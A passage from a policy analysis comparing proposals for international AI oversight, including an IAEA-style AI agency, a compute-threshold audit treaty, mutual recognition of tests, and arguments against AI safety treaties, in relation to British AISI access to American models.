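In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much stronger body, an International AI Agency that would grow out of the institutes' network. Its name and functions resemble those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The institutes would begin with joint evaluations, develop common safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips.

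Belfield argues that this threat would be credible because so few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each sensitive nuclear product has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The threat works against countries that import chips, but the United States designs most chips and largely decides who may buy them, so it would not persuade the United States to admit British testers. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

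Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty covering AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Auditors would examine each developer's models, security and management. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. AISI lacks that power on day 25 of the worked request.

Such a treaty would also require stronger evidence from tests, because an institute would need more proof to pause a project worth billions of dollars than to send a warning. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The proposals they review also disagree about where oversight should begin, with suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. States would have to agree on a threshold before the treaty could start, whereas an access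 agreement could begin with any model that an institute asked to see.

Some alternatives are meant to reduce the need for access. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the United States and the EU have committed to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. Under such agreements, each side accepts some of the other's checks. Extending this approach to AI could spare companies repeated tests, but European officials would have to trust American results for the models that worried them most.

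Europe could also build its own models. Uppsala University (2026) argues for a multinational partnership that pools computing power. Europe has roughly a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, and the gap will probably stay large until at least 2030. Like the planned British model, a European one would protect users from being cut off, but AISI would learn nothing from it about the next American model.

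### The case against treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, oppose binding agreements of any kind on American AI. They regard America's lead as central to its national security and argue that formal limits would let China catch up. They believe authoritarian states would not comply, and that governments in general break such commitments when their security or prosperity is at risk. They add that nobody agrees on what "safe" means, so an international standard might restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

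Most of this is aimed at treaties that would restrict what AI systems can do. An access agreement would not set safety standards or block releases. If AISI decided that a lawful political answer was unsafe, the American company could ignore that judgment.

They also argue that states would need deep access to models, data and code to monitor compliance, and that competition and security make it "highly unlikely that this access would be granted". This prediction is partly out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have let AISI examine their safeguards in some depth since January 2025. But the companies did this voluntarily, with no rival state involved, and did not hand over their weights. Access deep enough to police a treaty with China still looks unlikely.

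McBride and Thierer would presumably say that the record of voluntary cooperation shows that no agreement is needed. That was reasonable until the summer of 2026. Since then, the American government has twice interrupted cooperation that the companies had chosen, so a promise by Washington not to interfere with such cooperation would restrict the government more than the industry.
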